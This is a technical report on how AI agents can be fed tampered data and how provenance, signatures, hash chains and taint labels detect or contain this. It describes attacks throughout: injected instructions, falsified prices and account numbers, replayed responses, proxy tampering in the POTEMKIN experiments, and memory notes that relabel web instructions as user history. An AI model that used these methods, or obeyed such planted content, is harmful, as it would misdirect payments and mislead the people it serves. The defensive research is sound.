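# Detecting tampered environmental data in AI agent pipelines: input provenance, baselines and isolated reference data

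## How agents take in outside data, and how it can be tampered with

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps, calling other software to find information or take actions. People use agents to answer email, write code, search the literature and buy goods. An agent's environmental data is the material it reads during a task that neither its user nor its developer wrote, such as web pages, files, database records, sensor readings, the output of other programs and notes the agent stored earlier. Tampering means deliberately altering environmental data, or planting false data in it, to change what the agent does. An accidental error, such as a typo in a price list, is not tampering, even though it can cost a buyer just as much money.

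Defenders can detect tampering in three main ways. They can record where each piece of data came from and whether it changed on the way. They can compare new data, or the agent's own behaviour, with a stored description of what is normal. They can also keep an authoritative copy of the important facts somewhere outsiders cannot write to. The tampering each method can catch depends on how data enters the agent.

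### The agent loop

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that most agents run. The agent keeps one running text, the context, which at first holds only the developer's instructions, including a description of each available tool. When the user makes a request, the agent adds it to the context and sends the whole text to the language model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a short structured command such as "fetch this page". If it returns a tool call, ordinary program code runs the tool, which contacts the outside world, and the agent adds the result (the tool response) to the context. The agent then sends the longer text back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

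*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "retrieval tools" for tools that only read and "execution tools" for tools that act, for example by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. Many agents also have a memory of facts and past actions that can outlast a single task. The agent searches this memory when a later request seems to need it.

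The model can observe the outside world only through its context. Its information about a supplier's warehouse, for example, comes only as text. Traditional software keeps code separate from the data it works on. Choi and colleagues compare instructions to code and tool responses to data, but an agent's context holds both in one text, and nothing enforces the boundary between them.

### A purchasing agent

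A constructed example makes the steps easier to follow. The company, the supplier and all the figures in it are invented.

An employee of a small firm asks a purchasing agent to order and pay for 40 desk chairs from the firm's usual supplier if they are rated at least 4 out of 5 and cost no more than the market price. The agent calls a tool to fetch the supplier's catalogue page on an online marketplace, which gives a description, photographs and a price of €92 per chair. A second call returns the customer reviews, with an average rating of 4.3. A third queries a price feed, a data service that reports what comparable chairs sell for, and returns €95. Both conditions are met, so the agent looks up the supplier's bank details, which it saved in its memory after an earlier invoice, places the order and transfers €3,680.

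Outsiders can alter or add to nearly everything the agent read. The reviews are the easiest target, since anyone with a marketplace account can post one. The supplier controls the catalogue page and can write anything there, as can anyone who steals the supplier's password. Pictures are as open to manipulation as words. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a test in which the experimenters, playing a dishonest seller, altered one product photograph, and the browser agent ChatGPT Atlas recommended that product as "more premium" than its competitors.

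Similarly, if the firm keeps its invoices in a shared folder, anyone who can edit the folder can change an invoice before the agent opens it. To tamper with the price feed, an attacker has to get into the data company's systems or the connection. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* that sensors are an equivalent weak point for agents that run physical equipment, because forged readings can hide a real fault.

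Someone who controls a tool's code can change the data the tool returns to an agent. Hatami and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which an update made a third-party email tool secretly copy every message it processed to an attacker. The tool used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. The attacker in that case stole data but did not falsify any.

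Finally, attackers can tamper with an agent's memory. Kim and colleagues class direct manipulation of memory as an insider attack, the most powerful kind and the least practical. An outsider can do it indirectly by sending a false invoice and letting the agent store the account number itself. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe such an attack, in which the invoice arrives on Monday and a payment goes wrong on Tuesday. According to *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), a memory can be harmful even if it doesn't contain an instruction.

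An outsider usually cannot alter two parts of the context, the developer's instructions and the user's request (here, the employee's genuine request for 40 chairs). Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter neither, and Girrens and Wang also treat the request as trusted.

### Instructions and data

An attacker who can write to one of these places has a choice between two quite different things to put there.

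An attacker can tamper with the data an agent reads by inserting an instruction or by falsifying the data. Suppose an employee asks an agent to buy a chair, and a "review" of the chair tells the agent to send the attacker the employee's files. If the model treats that sentence as though the employee had typed it, the agent abandons or interrupts the purchase to send the files. False data contains no instruction to the agent. It could be a rating of 4.3 when customers gave 2.9, a lower price, a message with the wrong sender's name, or a different account number.

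The names for these two attacks vary. Kim and colleagues reserve "indirect prompt injection" for planted instructions and list "malicious data injection" separately, with attacker-supplied values for financial parameters as one example. Choi and colleagues use "indirect prompt injection" for the whole family of attacks and call planted instructions "instruction injection". The boundary between the two attacks is also somewhat unclear in practice, because a line such as "payments now go to the account below" both states a fact and asks for something.

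Still, an injected instruction is easier to detect in the purchasing agent's log than a changed account number. After a successful instruction injection, the log contains a step that nobody asked for, an email with attachments to a stranger. A supervisor who compares the log with the request will probably spot it. After a successful change of account number, the log shows what the employee requested, in a sensible order: fetched catalogue page, fetched reviews, queried price feed, looked up bank details, placed order, paid. Choi and colleagues observe the same about their own attack, in which the agent continues the user's task but uses attacker-controlled data. Girrens and Wang conclude that when a defence fixes the whole plan before the agent reads any outside data, the plan can be correct in every step and still send the money to the wrong account.

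So a filter that looks for commands will find none, and a check that the agent kept to its task will pass. Checking whether a value is plausible may not help either. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) describes an agent that has to find the store with the highest revenue. The true answer is Store B, with $450,000, but the altered tool response attributes that amount to Store A. No test of the amount's size would catch the change, because only the store is wrong.

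Tao and Yin measured the effect of such changes with a benchmark called ToxicBench, which leaves the correct figures in the source files and alters only what the tool returns. Across 118 data-analysis tasks and three common agent frameworks, a GPT model solved 92 to 99% of tasks when the tool responses were genuine. Altered responses lowered that by 26 to 39 percentage points. The tables have a dozen rows at most, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about production systems.

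False data can also manipulate an agent about as well as an explicit command can. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that fabricated reviews containing no instructions steered agents to the attacker's listing in 60.4% of queries, compared with 66.0% for injected commands and 0.7% without tampering.

Tampering can be hard to tell from ordinary marketing, which also influences an agent's choice. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) added one sentence of marketing to one of two otherwise identical products, then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Among six kinds of wording that won almost every time at equal prices, the extra price that the wording could offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At the top of that range, one sentence would be worth nearly €20 on the €92 chair. The models tested are mostly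 older ones, with GPT-4o as the reference. An agent can't tell from the wording alone whether a sentence calling the chair a best-seller is advertising or false data planted to change its choice, because that depends on whether the chair really is a best-seller.

### The POTEMKIN experiments

*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) is one of the larger studies of this kind of deception. Its test harness, POTEMKIN, is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy intercepts the response, alters it and passes it on, leaving the agent's model and instructions unchanged. The study covers more than 11,000 runs with five agents, built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3. All five models date from 2024, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

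In the first set of experiments, the agents had to judge whether a claim was true, using a search tool that returned ten passages. The experimenters replaced one, three or five of the ten with false ones. With untouched results, the agents gave a wrong verdict 7.9% of the time. The average error rate was 40.2% with one false passage, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. Most of the increase came from the first false passage, so an attacker can cause many errors without controlling most of what the agent reads.

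These rates leave out the runs in which an agent declined to give a verdict, so they overstate the share of all runs that went wrong. Error rates also varied widely between models. With five false passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet erred in 36.2% of its verdicts and Qwen2.5 in 76.2%. False passages in the flat style of a news agency misled the agents more often (54.8%) than formal ones full of citations (42.4%) or gossipy ones (36.9%), which suggests that screening for a suspicious tone is a poor way to detect false passages.

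The second set of experiments used false structure. The agents had to review the literature on a topic by following references through a real citation network of 9,878 papers, into which the experimenters had inserted fake papers that cited each other in a circle. An agent that keeps following the references goes round the circle until it uses up its ten tool calls, even if it accepts no false claim about the topic. On average, 59.1% of runs entered the false structure, compared with none when the network was clean. Agents that entered it spent about 55% of their steps through the network on fake papers.

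"Trap" slightly overstates the navigational effect, which is real but narrower than the headline rate. In the study's breakdown, fewer than 1% of runs went round the circle repeatedly. About 31% came back once and then ran out of calls. Another 27% never looped but took a fake paper at face value, which looks more like accepting false information than a navigational failure.

Zhan and colleagues then repeated a smaller version of both tests on five newer models, with at most 100 runs per model and test.

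| Model | Wrong verdicts, 5 of 10 passages false | Runs that entered the false structure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

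The newer models resisted false passages better, with an average error rate of 42.5%, but they did no better against the false structure, which they entered in 72.7% of runs on average. The older models' average of 59.1% is lower only because of Llama 3, which rarely used its tools. It did the citation task as intended in 8 of 450 runs and entered the structure in 7 of those 8. Without Llama 3, the other four older models also average 72.7%. The Claude models' results even moved in opposite directions on the two tests, although the retest used only circles of three papers and the original mixed several lengths. An agent that copes well with false statements may still follow false links, so testing one kind of resistance gives little information about the other.

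### How researchers keep score

Three measures recur in this field. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. The false positive rate of a detection check is the share of untampered cases that it flags as tampered.

No metric is much use alone. An agent that refuses to read anything has an attack success rate of zero, but it also can't complete a task such as buying a chair. Zhan and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they tested a simple defence, a prompt telling the agent to scrutinise its tool responses. The success rate of the false-passage attack fell from 41% to 14%, but benign utility also fell, from 83% to 54%. Zendel and colleagues tested two commercial or public detectors on genuine reviews and found false positive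 rates of 0% and 8%. On a page with 50 genuine reviews of the desk chair, the second detector would discard about four.

Attack success rates also depend on what experimenters count. An agent that gives a wrong answer after a false tool response might have given the same answer without it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) therefore distinguishes the adoption rate, how often corrupted content ends up in the final answer, from the override rate, how often it changes an answer that the agent gets right without the tool.

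### Five questions about any piece of data

When the purchasing agent reaches the payment step, it has an account number, a rating, a price and a few reviews. Five questions apply to each of these, and answering one does not answer the others.

The first question is who produced the data. The account number may have come from the supplier's own invoice or from an email by somebody using the supplier's name. The second is whether the data has changed. Even a number from a genuine invoice could have changed in the shared folder or in the agent's memory. The third is whether the source has the authority to make the claim. The marketplace collects the ratings and can report the average, but a figure of 4.3 that the supplier typed into its own product description is not evidence of what customers think. The fourth is whether the data is normal. It is unusual for a supplier that has used one bank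 for five years to suddenly name another, though companies do change banks.

A review can be false even if it comes from a known customer, arrives unaltered, expresses an opinion the customer is entitled to give, and resembles many other reviews. The customer may never have sat in the chair the review describes.

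## What a provenance record proves

Provenance is the record of who produced a piece of data and how it reached the agent. A good record can show where a price came from, who handled it, whether it has changed and how old it is, but not whether it is true.

### Origin, custody, integrity and freshness

The origin of a piece of data is whoever produced it. The supplier is the origin of the €92 price, even though the marketplace's server delivered it. Custody is the sequence of people and machines that held the data on its way to the agent, in this case the supplier, the marketplace and the tool that fetched the page.

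Integrity means that the data has not changed since a stated point, so it matters which point is chosen. A saved catalogue page may be identical to the page the agent downloaded this morning but differ from the one the supplier wrote, because someone changed it before the download. Freshness means that the data is recent enough for the decision at hand. Last year's price list may have a known origin and be unaltered, but still be too old for an agent to use when buying chairs.

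Data can pass all four checks and still be false, like a review of a chair the customer never sat in. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, make the same distinction for photographs. A file's provenance is its history, while its authenticity depends on factors such as whether the picture truthfully represents a real event.

### What to record

To check these properties later, the firm needs to save six things each time a tool returns data:

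- the identity of the source, preferably with the key it signs with, since a web address can change owners
- the retrieval time, taken from the agent's own clock
- the request that prompted the response, including a random number that the agent has never used before
- a hash of the content, which is a short fingerprint of the exact text
- the parent records, meaning the records of any earlier data that this request depended on
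- a signature from the source and another from the program that wrote the record

The ordinary program code that runs the tools should write the entire provenance record. If the language model wrote it, false text in the model's context could influence the record as well as the purchase.

### Hashes, signatures, chains and logs

A program calculates a cryptographic hash from the data alone. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 256 bits. Changing €92 to €93 in the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody has found a practical way to construct two inputs with the same hash. To check a saved page, a program hashes it again and compares the result with the recorded hash. Because hashing involves no secret, an intruder who can edit both the page and the record can replace the hash too. The check is reliable only if the recorded hash is stored where an attacker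 can't change it.

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, describes how someone can tamper with AI training data. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses. When the owner of an address lets it expire, anyone can buy it and put a different picture there. Buying enough addresses to tamper effectively with a dataset often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. The agencies recommend that whoever compiles the list attach a hash of each original picture, so that people who download the pictures can discard any that have changed.

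A digital signature links data to a particular signer. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. It hashes the data and uses the private key to calculate a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a holder of the private key signed exactly this data. An intruder who edits the page and its hash cannot produce a matching signature without the private key.

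This check assumes that the private key is still secret and that the verifier has the right public key. The public key usually comes from a registry or a certificate, which is a third party's statement that a key belongs to a named organisation. The check also assumes that the host, the computer that does the signing, has not been compromised. Malicious software on the supplier's server could use the key to sign a false price without stealing the key.

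Separate signatures don't reveal a missing record. If someone deletes the record of an inconvenient response, the remaining signatures are all still valid. A hash chain solves this by including the previous chain value in each new one:

$$H_n = \mathrm{SHA256}(H_{n-1} \,\|\, R_n)$$

Here $R_n$ is the new record and $\|$ joins two pieces of text. Deleting, inserting or reordering records changes every later value. Since anyone can recalculate a whole chain, the firm has to keep the latest value on another host. Signing each value would stop an intruder from rewriting the chain, but the intruder could still cut records off the end and present an earlier signed value as the latest.

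Checking one record in a chain of a million can take up to a million hash calculations. A Merkle tree reduces the work. A program hashes every record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. To prove that a log of a million records includes a particular record, the log's operator supplies about 20 hashes, which an auditor can combine with the record's own hash to recalculate the root.

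The operator of an append-only Merkle log regularly publishes a signed root. With a short list of hashes, the operator can prove that today's log still begins with all of yesterday's records in the same order. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, works this way. A dishonest operator could still show different roots to different people, so people who rely on the log need to compare the roots they receive. The operator can also log false records, which these checks would not detect.

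### Three tool responses and four attempts to tamper

In the purchasing example, the agent called three tools before it paid. Suppose, generously, that all three outside sources sign their responses and that each signature covers the content, request number and time. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| | Catalogue page | Reviews | Price feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Supplier | Marketplace | Data company |
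| Retrieval time | 10:02:05 | 10:02:09 | 10:02:14 |
| Request | Page for the desk chair, no. 8817 | Reviews for the product code on that page, no. 2390 | Price of chairs matching the description on that page, no. 6041 |
| Content | €92 | 4.3 out of 5 | €95 |
| Content hash | a41c… | 5e90… | c27b… |
| Parent record | None | Catalogue page | Catalogue page |

The agent's program signs each record and adds it to a hash chain. The chain starts with $H_0$, the hash of the employee's request, and ends with $H_3$, which the program copies to a second machine. Four attempts to tamper with the data give different results:

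| Attempt | Content hash matches | Source's signature is valid | Request number matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response altered in storage | No | No | Yes |
| Response altered in transit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Old response replayed | Yes | Yes | No |
| False price signed by the supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the storage case, an intruder changes the saved catalogue price from €92 to €94 before the agent rereads it to place the order. The new price is still below the market price and would add €80 to the bill. The program hashes the saved page, gets a hash other than a41c… and stops. Replacing the recorded hash wouldn't help the intruder, because the supplier's signature check would still fail and the chain would no longer lead to the $H_3$ on the second machine.

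As an example of alteration in transit, suppose the data company returned a market price of €85, and a proxy like the one in the POTEMKIN experiments changed it to €95 to make the supplier's price look fair. The agent calculated the content hash from the false response, so only the data company's signature reveals the change. HTTPS, the encryption that most websites use, would stop someone on the network from altering the response, but it would not stop a proxy that handles the response after decryption. It also leaves no signature for an auditor to check later.

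The replay uses a response that the data company signed last year, when comparable chairs cost €95 instead of today's €85. The old response is genuine, so its signature is valid, and the record shows today's retrieval time because that comes from the agent's clock. The buyer can detect the replay by checking the request number, since last year's signature covers a different one. A source that signs a page once and gives everyone the same copy can't include each buyer's request number. The buyer then has to rely on the signed time and set a maximum age, so an attacker can still reuse an old price until it reaches that age.

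In the last case the supplier signs a price of €92 when its real price is €112. The content is unchanged since signing, the signature is the supplier's own and the response answers today's request, so nothing in the record shows that the price is false. The same is true when an intruder takes over a source before it signs. The signature may still help the firm recover its money, because the supplier would find it hard to deny having quoted €92.

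Hashing the source files can't show whether a tool calculated its answer from them correctly. In Tao and Yin's example of the two stores, the source files are unaltered and would pass any hash check. The answer exists only in the tool's response, so only the tool can sign it, and a dishonest tool can sign a response that names the wrong store.

### W3C PROV and PROV-AGENT

Hashes and signatures protect a record but don't give it a structure that other software can parse. The World Wide Web Consortium published a common structure, W3C PROV, in 2013. Its three core classes are entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). The 4.3 rating would be an entity, the review lookup an activity and the marketplace an agent. Standard relations connect them, so a program can record that the lookup "used" the product code and generated the rating.

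*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends this structure to AI agents. It adds classes for the agent, its tool calls, and each call to a language model, including the exact prompt and response. Once a developer adds one line above a tool's code and sends model calls through a wrapper, the open-source program Flowcept saves the inputs and outputs automatically.

The demonstration workflow is modelled on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics model simulates options for the next one, and an agent using GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice influences later choices, so one bad sensor reading could affect thousands of layers. With the provenance record, a user can trace a faulty decision back through GPT-4o's response and the simulation to the sensor data, then forward to every layer that depended on that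 data. In the purchasing example, the same kind of search would find every order that relied on a review the firm now knows to be fake.

In this preliminary demonstration, the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, and the team did not measure how often the records led to the right cause. The design has no hashes or signatures, so an intruder who can write to the provenance database could change the history without leaving a trace in it.

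That omission appears to be common. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works related to tracing what agents do and found that few reported records protected against modification. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some systems. They also warn against reading too much into a complete record. A false item in memory can cause an action without being evidence that the action was right, and a graph of causes shows only that the item influenced the action.

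### Authenticated prompts and context

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, February 2026) describes a design that builds signatures and hash chains into the agent itself. The agent signs every prompt together with its identifier, the identifier of the prompt it came from and a policy listing permitted actions. A derived prompt can add restrictions but can't remove any. If an employee's request excludes payroll files, every later step excludes them too, whatever the model reads along the way.

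The agent's context (its history, results and saved state) gets a hash chain of its own:

$$H_{n+1} = \mathrm{SHA256}(H_n \,\|\, \sigma \,\|\, \text{result})$$

In this formula $\sigma$ is the agent's signature on the tool call, so every result is tied to a call that the agent made. Each call also carries a number that must match the current state of the context, so an attacker can't replay an old signed call. If someone inserts the line "User has admin role" into the saved history, the chain fails verification. Another system, MemLineage, signs each entry in an agent's memory.

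Rajagopalan and Rao report that they detected 100% of attacks in six categories, with no false positives and 1.8% overhead. These figures need independent confirmation because Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the design extends, and because the paper gives one representative attack per category and leaves the full evaluation to later appendices.

The guarantees also assume that the attacker can't break the cryptography, compromise the registry of agents and keys, or interfere with the company that runs the language model. The attacker may still control outside documents and databases, and the design protects against this less well than the detection rate suggests. When an authorised tool fetches a page with a false price for a chair, the tool signs the result and the program adds it to the chain as it would a true price. A policy that forbids reading payroll files still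 has to allow buying chairs, so it may not stop a purchase based on the false price. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their method does not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions.

### Signed email and content credentials

Email is one of the few kinds of outside data that often arrive with a signature. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sender's mail server signs the body and some of the headers, and the recipient's server checks the signature using a public key from the sending domain's public records. The check fails if an attacker changes the account number in an emailed invoice in transit, but it also fails if a mailing list adds a harmless footer.

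DKIM identifies the domain that signed a message, but not the person who wrote it. A thief who has the supplier's email password can send messages that the supplier's own server will validly sign, and a thief who registers a similar-looking domain can sign with that domain's key. The signature also helps the agent only if its email tool returns the result of the check along with the message text.

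For photographs, video and other media, the main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera or editing program attaches a manifest, a signed list of statements about the file's origin, edits and any use of AI. The manifest includes a hash of the content, which no longer matches if even one bit of the content changes, as *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) explains. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file are each enough to remove the manifest, so its absence is not evidence for or against a picture being genuine.

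A valid manifest proves little about the scene. Verification cannot reveal an edit that nobody recorded (*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, 2026). An attacker can also remove a manifest and attach a new one with different statements. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) calls this re-signing. The new signature would be valid for the attacker's key.

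Golaszewski and colleagues examined recent versions of the C2PA specifications and found that even the promised protection against changes was unreliable. The cryptography itself is sound, but the rules for using it leave gaps:

- Checking whether a certificate's issuer has revoked it is optional. After a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation.
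- The signed data contains no reference to the separate timestamp, so an attacker can replace the timestamp without detection.
- The signature can leave out parts of a file. The researchers changed the location in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning.
- Certificates expire. An image from an Arizona state pilot programme passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

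Some of Golaszewski and colleagues' suggestions went into the Pixel 10 Pro and the January 2026 version of the C2PA specifications. The April version addressed none of their remaining concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

### How much outside data is signed

Very few images on the web seem to carry content credentials. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a news industry standards body, checks for manifests in the images its Metawatch crawler fetches. Its *C2PA content credentials* page lists 15 manifests among 6,845 images, or 0.22%, for the run of 1 July 2026. The share in May was 0.09%. These counts are too small to establish a trend, and one crawler's sample may not resemble the pages a purchasing agent visits. Some manifests also fail the validity check.

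More devices can now sign what they record. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, written by advocates of the standard, lists Google's Pixel 10 phone and a professional Sony video camera among the recent additions. But a camera's signature is of little use to an agent if the marketplace removes it when the seller uploads the picture.

Nobody seems to have published a similar count for customer reviews, price feeds or tool responses. Probably very few of them carry a signature that an agent could check, because ordinary web pages and database results don't come with one. Email is the main exception. Google and Yahoo have required DKIM signatures from bulk senders since 2024.

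### Whether to sign everything

Signing all of an agent's data is practical because an ordinary computer can hash a web page in less than a millisecond, and signing the hash takes little longer. The same data and key always give the same result. Rewording a sentence can get it past a text filter but breaks its signature. After a bad purchase, the firm can use signed records to work out what the agent read, which source supplied it and which other orders it affected.

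A firm can sign only the data it receives. It can sign a supplier's catalogue page on arrival and later prove that its copy hasn't changed since, but it can't add the signature that the supplier left out. Rejecting everything without a source's signature would be unworkable at present, because that rule would discard 6,830 of the 6,845 images in the IPTC's sample. It would also accept data from any dishonest seller with a valid key, including one who alters a product photograph before signing it.

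Signing is well worth the small effort for data the firm controls, such as its own invoices, saved bank details and agent logs. There, a missing or invalid signature is a strong sign of tampering or a fault, because every genuine item should have a valid one. For outside data, the firm can check any available signature, record a hash and the retrieval time for everything else, and treat an unsigned page as unverified rather than suspicious.

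The NSA and its partners recommend using authoritative sources where possible, hashing data in storage and in transit, and signing the original version of a dataset. Whoever changes the data should sign the new version, and an append-only, signed database should keep the history so that no single party can alter it unnoticed. The agencies acknowledge that a firm may sometimes need to delete old material from this database. They also caution that content credentials alone don't show whether something is true.

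Most of this advice concerns data for training AI models, but its warning about material collected from the open web also applies to agents. Such material has no trusted original to hash, and there is no realistic limit on how much a page may legitimately change between visits. The agencies suggest relying on claims that appear on many independent sites, and they advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until some form of trust infrastructure exists. A purchasing agent can hardly avoid using such data, since its job is to read web pages. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), which several of the same agencies co-wrote, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which may rule out transferring €3,680 to an account number from an old email.

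## Carrying provenance through summaries and memory

A hash or signature covers one exact text, but a language model seldom passes text on unchanged. Suppose the purchasing agent reads a catalogue page, fifty reviews and an old invoice, then writes "Reliable supplier, pay to the account on the March invoice." That sentence has no single origin, because anything in the context may have influenced it. The agent did write it, so the agent's signature on it would be valid even if half the reviews were fake.

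The problem outlasts the task if the agent saves the sentence. Many agents store short summaries in memory instead of the original pages. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), provenance is usually the first thing lost, because summarising merges many episodes with known sources into one summary with no sources. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a web page contains an instruction to resume a workflow called PM-A011 whenever the agent sets up monitoring. The agent saves this as a "user workflow memory", so in a later task the web page's instruction looks like the user's own habit.

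Xu and colleagues had six small open models write memory notes, using a prompt that asked for helpful memories but not for sources. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a common benchmark for attacks on agents, 95.8% to 100% of the notes made from malicious content presented it as user history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. The models have at most 14 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may keep track of sources better. But an attacker can also write a phrase such as "the user confirmed this", so its presence in a note doesn't prove that the user did.

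### Taint labels

Software security has an older technique for following data through a program, called information-flow control. It attaches a taint label to each piece of data, a mark that records which untrusted sources influenced it and passes to whatever is derived from it. The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). When a program combines two pieces of data, it also combines their labels with an operation called a join, written ⊔:

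$$T \sqcup T = T \qquad T \sqcup U = U \qquad U \sqcup U = U$$

An untrusted label means only that somebody outside the trusted group could have influenced the data, not that the data is false. A more detailed scheme labels data with the set of people who could have written to it, and the join of two labels is the union of their sets.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents in Microsoft's FIDES system. Ordinary program code, not the model, keeps the labels. Nobody can reliably tell from a model's output which inputs shaped it, so FIDES conservatively gives every output the combined labels of everything in the model's context.

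Take a payment decision with three inputs:

| Input | Who can write to it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | The employee | T |
| The supplier's entry in the accounting system | The accounts department | T |
| Customer reviews | Anyone with a marketplace account | U |

The decision's label is T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U. One of Costa and colleagues' standard policies permits a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The program therefore blocks the payment, even if the agent copied the account number from the accounting system and no review mentions an account. This harmless case gets the same label as one in which a fake review supplied the number.

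### How labels spread

The purchasing agent first fetches the supplier's catalogue page. That page is untrusted, so the agent makes every later call in an untrusted context. If it saves a note about the supplier, the note is untrusted too, and any later task that reads the note has an untrusted context from that point on.

Researchers call this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end state, in which every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. Kim and colleagues warn that label creep can make agents unusable unless designers find safe, automatic rules for removing labels.

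Costa and colleagues measured the loss of utility on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, which span four simulated settings. The table shows benign utility with GPT-4o as a percentage, averaged over five runs. The last column is the unweighted mean of the four settings.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
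| Ordinary agent, labels and policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, labels and policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Checking labels halved the ordinary agent's utility. Travel escaped because the policies let many travel tools run in an untrusted context.

FIDES recovers part of the loss by keeping untrusted data out of the model's context. When a tool returns untrusted text, the program stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, for example to forward three emails without reading them. To get information from the text, the model can query a second, isolated model that has no tools. The designers can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no, so the untrusted text contributes only one bit to the plan.

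This raised mean utility under policy checks from 41.9% to 50.0%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model from 2024, the advantage over the ordinary agent grew to 16 points, mainly because o1 handled the variables better. Newer models would probably do better, but some failures don't depend on the model. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

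Costa and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against any agent with policy checks, compared with 152 successes against the ordinary agent without them. However, they marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, an advantage a real firm wouldn't have. They also didn't count cases in which planted text changed the wording of an answer but not the agent's plan, which is how false data often works. A restricted answer doesn't help much against false data either, because a false rating of 4.3 can sell the chairs through a single bit, a "yes" to "Is the rating at least 4?"

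CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates the plan from the data more strictly. Wang and colleagues say it isolates control flow (which steps the agent takes) from data flow (the values it uses) and restricts how outside data can influence the agent. This should stop a catalogue page from adding a step to the purchase, but not from supplying a false price.

Labels can also miss influence that doesn't show up in the values themselves. FIDES's formal guarantee covers data that passes directly into a tool call, but not information carried by the choice or order of calls. Girrens and Wang address this in SPA by also labeling the conditions under which a step runs. If the plan is to pay only when the rating is at least 4, the payment inherits the rating's label, even though the payment order doesn't include the rating. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that tracking without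 such labels is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they are in an agent's context. However, the extra labels make the problem of labels spreading worse.

### Splitting the work among several agents

One possible remedy is to give the reviews to one agent and the payments to another. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used a simulation without a language model to test how much this kind of split can help. They generated random tasks, mostly of 20 tool calls, divided the calls among several agents and let some calls introduce a "sensitive" label. They then measured the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it. Their labels mark sensitive data rather than untrusted data, but they combine in the same way.

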